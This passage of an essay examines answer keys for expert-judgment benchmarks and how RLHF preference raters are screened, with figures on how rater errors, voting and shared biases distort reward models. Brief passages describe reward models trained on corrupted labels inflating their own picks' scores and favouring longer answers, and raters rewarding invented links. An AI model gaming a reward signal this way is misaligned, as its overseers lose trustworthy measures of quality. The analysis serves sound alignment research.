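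In the last step, Baig and colleagues kept only clear differences. A pair qualified if a researcher felt strongly about the preference after discussion and that researcher's scores for the two proposals were at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them far more pairs. Among those, raising the minimum gap from one point to two increased agreement from 64% to 79%. This left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

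For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues made that estimate by randomly picking one reader's score for each proposal and checking which was higher. The two scores could come from different readers. If a strict reader gives the better proposal a 3 and a generous reader gives the worse one a 4, the method records a disagreement, even though both might have preferred the better proposal if they had seen the two together.

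When Baig and colleagues used only people who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% may therefore be a slight underestimate of how often one researcher agrees with another. It also depends on a few proposals, since agreement falls to about 70% without the four that appeared most often.

Nineteen AI models scored between 41% and 60% on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and most of the others were close to chance.

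### What the filters leave out

As with the raters earlier, agreement can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, two researchers will agree on 77% of pairs whether each is right 87% of the time or only 13%. Filtering by confidence or score gap doesn't solve this problem.

The filters could even make the problem worse. If most researchers wrongly believe that a fashionable technique will keep working, they will feel confident about proposals that use it, score them well above the rest and agree with one another. The filters would then tend to keep the pairs in which this mistaken belief determined the preferred proposal.

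Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In 17% of them, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems, but another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts nobody yet knew, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% came from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

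The disagreements about unknown facts matter most for a test of expertise, because a good researcher is largely someone whose expectations turn out to be right. But honest researchers will feel unsure about pairs that involve these disagreements, so the confidence filter tends to remove those pairs and leave a test that is easier than the job. The 45 questions produced 135 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, and at most 18 are in the final test. Someone who does well on those 18 might do no better than chance on the rest, where the experts rarely agreed.

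Baig and colleagues kept some pairs on which not everyone agreed. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers who had read the proposals favoured the one marked as worse in the key. Removing those 16 would raise the agreement figure a lot without making anyone a better judge. It would also remove any case in which one researcher had noticed something the others had missed.

The key also reflects a few people's views. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and four of the ten supplied none. A rater with a high score might have excellent judgment or might share that researcher's taste.

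Without the filters, however, the researchers' choices can be almost impossible to interpret. Baig and colleagues also had the researchers compare human-written proposals with AI-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. They chose each kind about half the time. The AI proposals may have been just as good, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they may have been choosing almost at random.

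### Intended quality as the key

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not use court decisions to decide which legal brief is better, because the facts and the law can make a strong brief lose or a weak one win. A lawyer who always picked the winning brief might be good at predicting rulings rather than at assessing the quality of briefs.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels: excellent, good and intermediate. They used 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as rewriting a clause to favour the client or drafting questions for potential jurors. The instructions for each task differed only in a profile of six qualities, including precision and completeness, and the researchers set all six to the same level. The model wrote 50 versions of every task at every level, so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good draft.

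Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the documents. For some tasks, they compared two documents at a time and picked the better one. For others, they scored each document against a rubric of criteria that other lawyers had written for that task. Yang and colleagues then checked how often the document with the higher intended level won or scored higher, counting a tied score as half.

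| Method | Judgments | Intended order recovered | Median time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 1,530 | 66.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with a rubric | 1,539 | 54.2% | 4.7 minutes |

The rubrics did little better than chance and took more than twice as long. One reason may be that the criteria were too coarse. On a single criterion, two documents from different levels got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. If a criterion gives one point for mentioning a filing deadline, a document that explains the deadline well scores the same as one that barely mentions it.

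Pooling the lawyers' judgments made the difference between the methods much larger. For each task, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each lawyer were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The actual pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order 91% of the time. Pooled rubric scores did so only 57% of the time, because averaging doesn't help much when each score carries almost no information about the difference.

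### Whether the intended order is right

The labels "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" describe the quality the researchers asked the model for, which it may not always have produced. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed this method of varying quality and found the differences realistic, but didn't confirm the order of every pair. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare documents from adjacent levels. It preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

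Other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, gave agreement of up to 90%. The researchers chose a less obvious difference so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. This choice was reasonable for comparing two methods of judging, since an error in the key affects both, but it would be a serious weakness in a test of individual lawyers.

If the intended order is right for every pair, the lawyers were right 67% of the time. If it is right for 80% of pairs, they were right about 78% of the time. If it is right for only 67%, they could have been right every time. The score alone doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth.

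Document length makes the answer key even harder to trust. In 99.3% of the pairs, the document with the higher intended level was also longer, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A rater who always picked the longer document without reading either would score 99.3%, far above the lawyers. Eight AI models that judged the same material in pairs scored between 59.9% and 89.0%, but the higher scores aren't good evidence of legal judgment because they could have come from favoring longer documents.

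Yang and colleagues then made the weaker document the longer one. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, they had the model write a new version of the weaker one with about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything except length, and L is the effect of length, then

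50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About two-thirds of the original preference for excellent documents was therefore associated with length, and the lawyers would have chosen them about 57% of the time if the lengths had been equal. With only 12 lawyers, the true value of Q could be between about 1 and 13 points.

The lawyers may have been right to change their minds, because a document three times as long may be better if it covers exceptions that the short one left out. In that case, the intended order was wrong for the new pairs, so the result doesn't prove that the lawyers were fooled by length. An examiner could avoid this problem by deleting one essential clause from an otherwise identical document.

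The results by experience are just as hard to interpret. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the document with the higher intended level 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. An employer who trusted the key would hire the junior lawyers, even though the senior lawyers may have had less patience with long documents, as their clients might too, or may have noticed errors that the extra analysis introduced. Only seven senior lawyers took part, so a few unusual people could also explain the gap.

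### Which keys can expose an incompetent expert

Suppose nearly all lawyers in a field believe a certain clause protects their clients, but courts have started refusing to enforce it. One lawyer has read the rulings and marks down any contract that relies on the clause.

She would fail a test whose answer key was based on other lawyers' opinions. Confidence filters wouldn't help, because her colleagues are sure of themselves, and discussion would help only if she persuaded them. She might well fail with a key based on intended quality too, because a model that learned from lawyers' documents would probably put the clause into its excellent versions, since careful lawyers always include it. But if the examiner took the answer from the rulings, she would pass and her colleagues would fail.

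| Source of the key | Can it show that most experts are wrong? | Why a good judge might lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Results of experiments | Yes, about what happened | The published result was a fluke |
| Other experts' opinions | No | The other experts share a mistake |
| Intended quality | Only if the documents differ as intended | The "better" document is just longer |
| A confirmed planted fault | Yes, about that kind of fault | The fault is too trivial to matter |

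BrainBench is therefore the only one of the three tests that could show that a whole profession predicts poorly, although this is different from judging quality poorly. TASTE measures conformity, so it can identify someone with unusual views but not whether that person is incompetent or ahead of everyone else. JudgmentBench is somewhere in between. Its differences were made on purpose, like faults planted in code, but were not checked individually, so a score mostly measures agreement with what an AI model produces when told to be excellent.

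A company that hires raters to match its own researchers' choices wants conformity, and discussion and confidence ratings can help make the researchers' answers more consistent. But it would be a mistake to describe the result as a test of whether the raters or the researchers are right.

Baig and colleagues' key could in principle become a test of who is right if someone carried out the proposals and compared the findings. They would have to carry out all the proposals or a random selection, because otherwise only those that researchers already liked would be tested. Each proposal is for a project that takes two people four months, so the 50 in the final test would need about 33 person-years of work. Someone would still have to judge which findings were the most useful.

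## How preference raters are chosen and what their errors do to a model

Three AI developers have described in detail how they chose preference raters. Two looked for people who agreed with the developer's own researchers, so their screening tested conformity, like the test built on safety proposals. The third looked for people who wrote well.

### Agreement with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of its chatbot ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists four criteria used to choose them. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared both sets of results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7, and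 said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a writing mark of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment.

A 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers is strict enough to exclude an able candidate. Suppose the researchers are right about 90% of pairs, the candidate is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of pairs, so the candidate would on average just miss the cutoff. A less able candidate who shared the researchers' mistakes could pass.

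The screened raters later agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This gives no support to the screening, but it doesn't prove that the screening was useless, because it partly tested sensitivity to offensive content, and people can agree on bad answers.

The researchers also changed their priorities between phases, telling raters to put helpfulness first during training data collection and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who chose a useful answer with a small falsehood in it might have been right in the first phase and wrong in the second. When a developer grades candidates against its own opinion, they need a new test each time that opinion changes.

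Meta set a longer examination for the raters of its Llama 2 model, which Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe in four parts:

1. A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part.
2. Forty-two questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them, with 80% agreement required.
3. Thirty-one questions on grading and ranking answers, with Meta's team members supplying the key. Candidates had to match it on more than 26.
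4. Written replies to at least six of 18 requests, with an average mark above 4.

The third part is the closest to a rater's daily work, and its pass mark is high. If every question had two options, a candidate who agreed with the team 90% of the time would have an 81% chance of passing. With 80% agreement, the chance would be only 23%, and a guesser would almost never pass. The test should therefore have been very good at excluding careless people, but it would also have excluded most careful readers whose standards differed somewhat from the team's.

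### Selection by writing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with an AI system would also be better judges of its answers. They could assess someone's writing quickly, but to check that person's choices they would have had to judge the AI's answers themselves.

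The researchers began with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers reviewed only that group and kept the ones whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They didn't filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. When they checked afterwards, the workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor.

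The workers may have been more accurate than their 63% agreement with the researchers suggests, because the researchers could be wrong too. If the two groups' errors were independent, the workers were right about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time, and about 72% if the researchers were right 80% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers reviewed only the more prolific workers, so they selected people for output first and writing second. On a site that pays by the task, a worker can produce more by reading less. Selecting for output also meant that a typical member of this group supplied about 4% of the data, so one person's habits could affect thousands of choices. As in the experiment with imitations of novelists, nobody tested the assumption that good writers are good judges.

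Academic studies usually have much looser requirements. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used Prolific to recruit raters who were fluent in English, used a desktop computer and had an approval rate of at least 95% in earlier studies. Software screened out bots and suspicious response patterns. Checks like these, and the attention checks in the neuroscience study, help establish that a real person is doing the work, but they don't show whether that person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

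### What developers have disclosed since

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models, up to August 2025. Nearly all the detail about raters came from the three papers above. OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models add nothing about hiring or screening. Anthropic says in its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside companies engage and manage the workers who pick preferred outputs. Google says it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for some of its data collection. Chalkidis found nothing on the selection of raters for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

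Even the early accounts are unclear about who was tested. Chalkidis thinks Meta's four tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, while Touvron and colleagues say the tests were for their "different data collection tasks". An outsider can't tell from these documents whether screening has become stricter since 2022 or has nearly disappeared. Nvidia has been unusually open in publishing its instructions to raters, including the example about Euro 2024.

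### Raters who contradict themselves

None of the three developers describes using hidden repeats to screen raters, although repeats need no answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded choices don't reflect real preferences, and they looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets.

In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and some scored the same reply to the same message more than once. One person gave a chatbot's answer to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. The researchers studied 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion. These cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. Across all pairs of identical or nearly identical material, the scores differed by at least 15 points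 about 20% of the time.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests. In three of those pairs, both requests meant the same thing in different words. For those three, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave a 100 to one of two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to the other.

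The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

That is a large effect for a clean-up that looks routine, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, so the link between consistency and severity may partly reflect how people used the scale. Hodgson's wine accreditation test had the same weakness, because a judge who gave only bronze and silver could pass it. His weighted kappa, which takes a judge's scoring habits into account, would be a fairer measure.

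Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, and contradictions remained among people who had passed attention checks. A company that wants consistent raters will therefore have to measure consistency directly.

### An experiment with swapped choices

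Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the thing they chose for the thing they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. Wu tested for this effect in preference rating. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained ten of their choices on a separate page that showed only the chosen answer. For four of the ten, the page instead showed the rejected answer, presented as the one they had chosen.

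Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. Many explained why the answer they had rejected was better. One had picked an answer saying that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus. When it was swapped for an answer that called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu takes this as a sign that people form their preferences while answering, which would make the choices in preference data unstable. The experiment gives only limited support for that, because the swap came after the choice. In a real project, the developer would have recorded the original choice, which may have been sensible. Many of the pairs were also probably close, since participants agreed with the choices already recorded for them only 56% of the time, and two mediocre answers are easy to confuse.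 And some participants noticed more than they reported, as nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to any swap.

The result is more worrying for anyone who relies on raters' explanations. These participants explained choices they hadn't made, and their explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Alexander's friend had pointed to faults in *Ancient Gate* that someone else could check, but a rater could call almost anything specific and accurate.

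### How random errors change the scores

Statisticians call the formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability of choosing one of them, the Bradley–Terry model. To see what the reward model learns from many choices, we can turn it around. If a share *p* of the choices favour answer A over answer B, the gap between their scores, *a* and *b*, that fits the choices best is

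a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If careful raters would choose A 88% of the time, the gap is 2. Now suppose that each choice has a chance *e* of being reversed at random, perhaps because the rater clicked the wrong button or didn't read. The share that favours A becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

The errors pull the share towards 50%, and the gap shrinks with it.

| Choices reversed at random | Share favouring A | Learned gap |
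|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.3 |

If raters make only random errors, and make them less than 50% of the time, the better response will still be preferred more often. With enough data, a developer will then get the right order even from quite poor raters.

This depends on the error rate being the same everywhere. Suppose raters reverse 40% of their choices about contract law and 10% of those about cookery. A gap of 2 between two legal answers will shrink to 0.3, while a gap of 0.5 between two recipes will shrink only to 0.4. The reward model will then learn a larger difference between the recipes than between the legal answers.

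Wu tested the effect of random errors by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's published preference data, about 160,000 pairs, and training reward models on the result. The average gap halved at 16% reversed labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. The formula predicts that a gap of 2 will halve at about 20% and a very small gap at 25%, so the results roughly agree with it, although the larger model tolerated more errors than predicted.

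When 10% of the labels were reversed, the small model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. We'd expect this if random errors mostly preserve the order, but a developer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss a decline in the raters' work.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the picking helped. At 50%, it was no better than choosing at random, because the labels no longer contained any information. But the model trained on those labels gave its picks higher and higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The model also tended to score longer answers higher, even though the labels didn't favor them.

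Random errors also make each label less informative, so the developer needs more labels. Doubtful choices can still be worth keeping, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that low-confidence choices helped their reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

### Why a vote removes some errors and not others

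A developer can also reduce random errors by having several people judge each pair and taking the majority's choice. If raters are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, five of them will produce the right majority with probability

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76.

| Raters voting | Majority right if each is right 65% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
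|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% |
| 17 | 90% | 34% |

Voting helps in the second column and does harm in the third, because it amplifies whatever most raters tend to do.

Taking a majority vote among raters helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, one rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time, but independent errors would have given 81%. Some pairs were probably hard for everyone, and on others the raters may have shared a habit that the researchers didn't have.

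Confident detail can mislead many raters in the same way. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers. The workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Clicking on the addresses would have revealed this, but the researchers hadn't expected the workers to check much, and an answer with a source looks better than one without.

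Suppose two answers are equally good except that one has an invented link, and 60% of raters choose that one. If the developer records every choice, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the answer with the invented link. If the developer records only the majority choice of five raters, that answer wins 68% of the time and the gap rises to 0.77. Adding more raters to the vote makes the mistake look more certain, and with 101 per pair the same answer would win about 98% of the time.

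Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through what happens next. They are interested in raters who are under stress, perhaps from reading disturbing material, and who may come to prefer soothing answers. If a fraction *f* of the choices come from such raters, and stress raises their chance of picking the soothing answer by δ, the overall share shifts by

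f × δ.

If 20% of choices are affected and those choices shift by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the soothing answer, and the reward model scores that answer about 0.12 higher. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change the shift, because the formula doesn't include the number of raters.

That is small, but the last stage of training can enlarge it. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving too far from how it started. In the ideal case, a lead of Δ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3, so a model that started out giving the soothing answer 50% of the time will give it 77% of the time.

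These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that preference raters' choices shift in this way, and most of what researchers know about stress in this kind of work comes from people who screen harmful content. Their formula also applies to any other habit raters share, such as a liking for long answers, for which the legal study gave better evidence.

They also show that shared working conditions can make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. For example, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provide about as much independent information as 48 raters if the correlation between the choices of people in the same group is 0.1. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters.

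### What an expert's choice is worth

If errors are independent, it takes a majority vote of 17 raters who are each right 65% of the time to judge one pair as reliably as a single rater who is right 90% of the time. For learning small differences across many pairs, a label's value is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where *p* is the rater's accuracy. A label from the 90% rater is then worth about seven times as much as one from the 65% rater (0.64 versus 0.09). A company should therefore be willing to pay the 90% rater five times as much per choice, but not 20 times as much.

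A company can save money by matching raters to subjects, without hiring better raters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time on law and 60% on medicine, and another is the reverse. Assigning questions at random gives an average accuracy of 75%. Sending each question to the rater who is better in that field raises accuracy to 90%, and by the same formula the company then needs about 60% fewer choices for the same precision. To do this, it has to test raters separately in each field, as the wine economists' results for Pinotage suggest.

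A few expert choices can also reveal an error that the ordinary raters share. The company could ask experts to judge 300 pairs in which one answer has a link, and to check the link before choosing. Suppose the ordinary raters chose the answer with the link 60% of the time, the experts chose it 50% of the time, and the two disagreed on 40% of the pairs. The 10-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17, which is enough to show that the ordinary raters have a bias and roughly how large it is. These 300 expert choices would be enough even if the company had a million ordinary ones. But the company has to suspect already that links influence its raters, and the experts must not share the bias. Lawyers, for instance, would be a poor choice for testing whether other raters favour long answers, because they may favour them too.

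It's less clear which pairs the experts should judge. In one of Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated the reward model's gap, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it mostly intact. If the result holds, it is a strong reason to give experts the close pairs. But it is surprising, because clear pairs should teach a model more about what makes an answer good, so reversing them should do more damage. Someone should repeat the experiment before a company uses it to decide how to spend its expert budget.

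### Whether skill is the right thing to select for

All these calculations assume that each pair has a right answer, but Coyne thinks only some of the questions raters decide have one. His three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority) lead to different ways of choosing them.

OpenAI fits the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and chose raters who matched them, so a rater who disagreed with them was wrong by definition. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in the second role because its researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would judge well.

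For raters who supply evidence about facts, he recommends choosing subject experts. His example is judging whether an AI system has given the correct dose of a medicine. A blind test with planted errors suits this role well, because the examiner knows the right dose and a candidate's values don't affect it. Such a test also works for judging craft when the fault is plain, such as a narrator who contradicts herself.

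Ratings can also be evidence of what people think. To learn whether a community finds a song lyric offensive, a developer needs a representative group of its members, or someone who knows the community well. A lone dissenter in such a group isn't making an error, and agreement between raters is a poor measure of their quality, because if 30% of the community is offended, the best data will show 30% of raters disagreeing with the majority.

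For politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position, Coyne favours the third role, in which raters represent the public. He says the developer must draw them at random or make them representative, and must accept their decision even when it disagrees. None of the three companies chose its raters that way. Most of OpenAI's raters who answered a survey were under 35, and about half were in Southeast Asia, while all of Anthropic's were in the United States.

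When people disagree about what is harmful, a skill test and a majority vote can look like ordinary quality control and still nearly erase a minority view. Suppose 30% of the public think a certain joke is harmful, but a developer's staff see nothing wrong with it. The developer tests applicants on similar jokes, and 90% of those who share the staff's view pass, compared with 40% of the others. The share who object then falls from 30% of the public to 16% of the raters. If the developer takes the majority view of five raters, the chance that the majority objects is 3%, compared with 16% without the test.

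Consistency filters can also bias a group of raters, though less obviously, since they don't refer to anyone's opinion. In PluriHarms, the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so removing them made the group stricter about harm. This improved the data if their leniency came from carelessness, but if they were sincerely lenient and applied that view unevenly, it excluded people whose opinions should have counted. The developer would have to ask the raters which it was, because the ratings alone aren't enough to determine it.

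Raters who serve as representatives also seem to need some competence. Someone who doesn't read the answers can't represent anyone, and courts choose jurors at random but still expect them to follow the evidence. It is therefore reasonable to check that raters have read and understood what they are judging. Meta's 90% pass mark in grammar isn't justified for this role, because it would exclude many people who write English as a second language and whose views on harm are as relevant as anyone else's.

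The opposite worry is that developers will call a question a matter of values to avoid being told they are wrong. Lay readers who preferred easier prose may have had different tastes from the trained readers, but someone who prefers an answer because of its invented link has made a mistake, and would probably admit it on learning that the link was fake. Developers can separate the two cases by showing raters the relevant facts and letting them choose again. If raters change their minds, they lacked knowledge, and a test could have detected that. If they don't, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

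Most answers raise both kinds of question at once. A reply to a frightened patient contains a dose, which a pharmacist can check, and a tone, which other patients can judge better. Coyne recommends splitting the job, so that each part has its own raters, instructions and way of combining the raters' choices. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much a kind tone should count against a slightly unclear dose. He admits his proposal doesn't settle this, because the developer would again have to choose whether to decide alone, consult experts or let the public decide.
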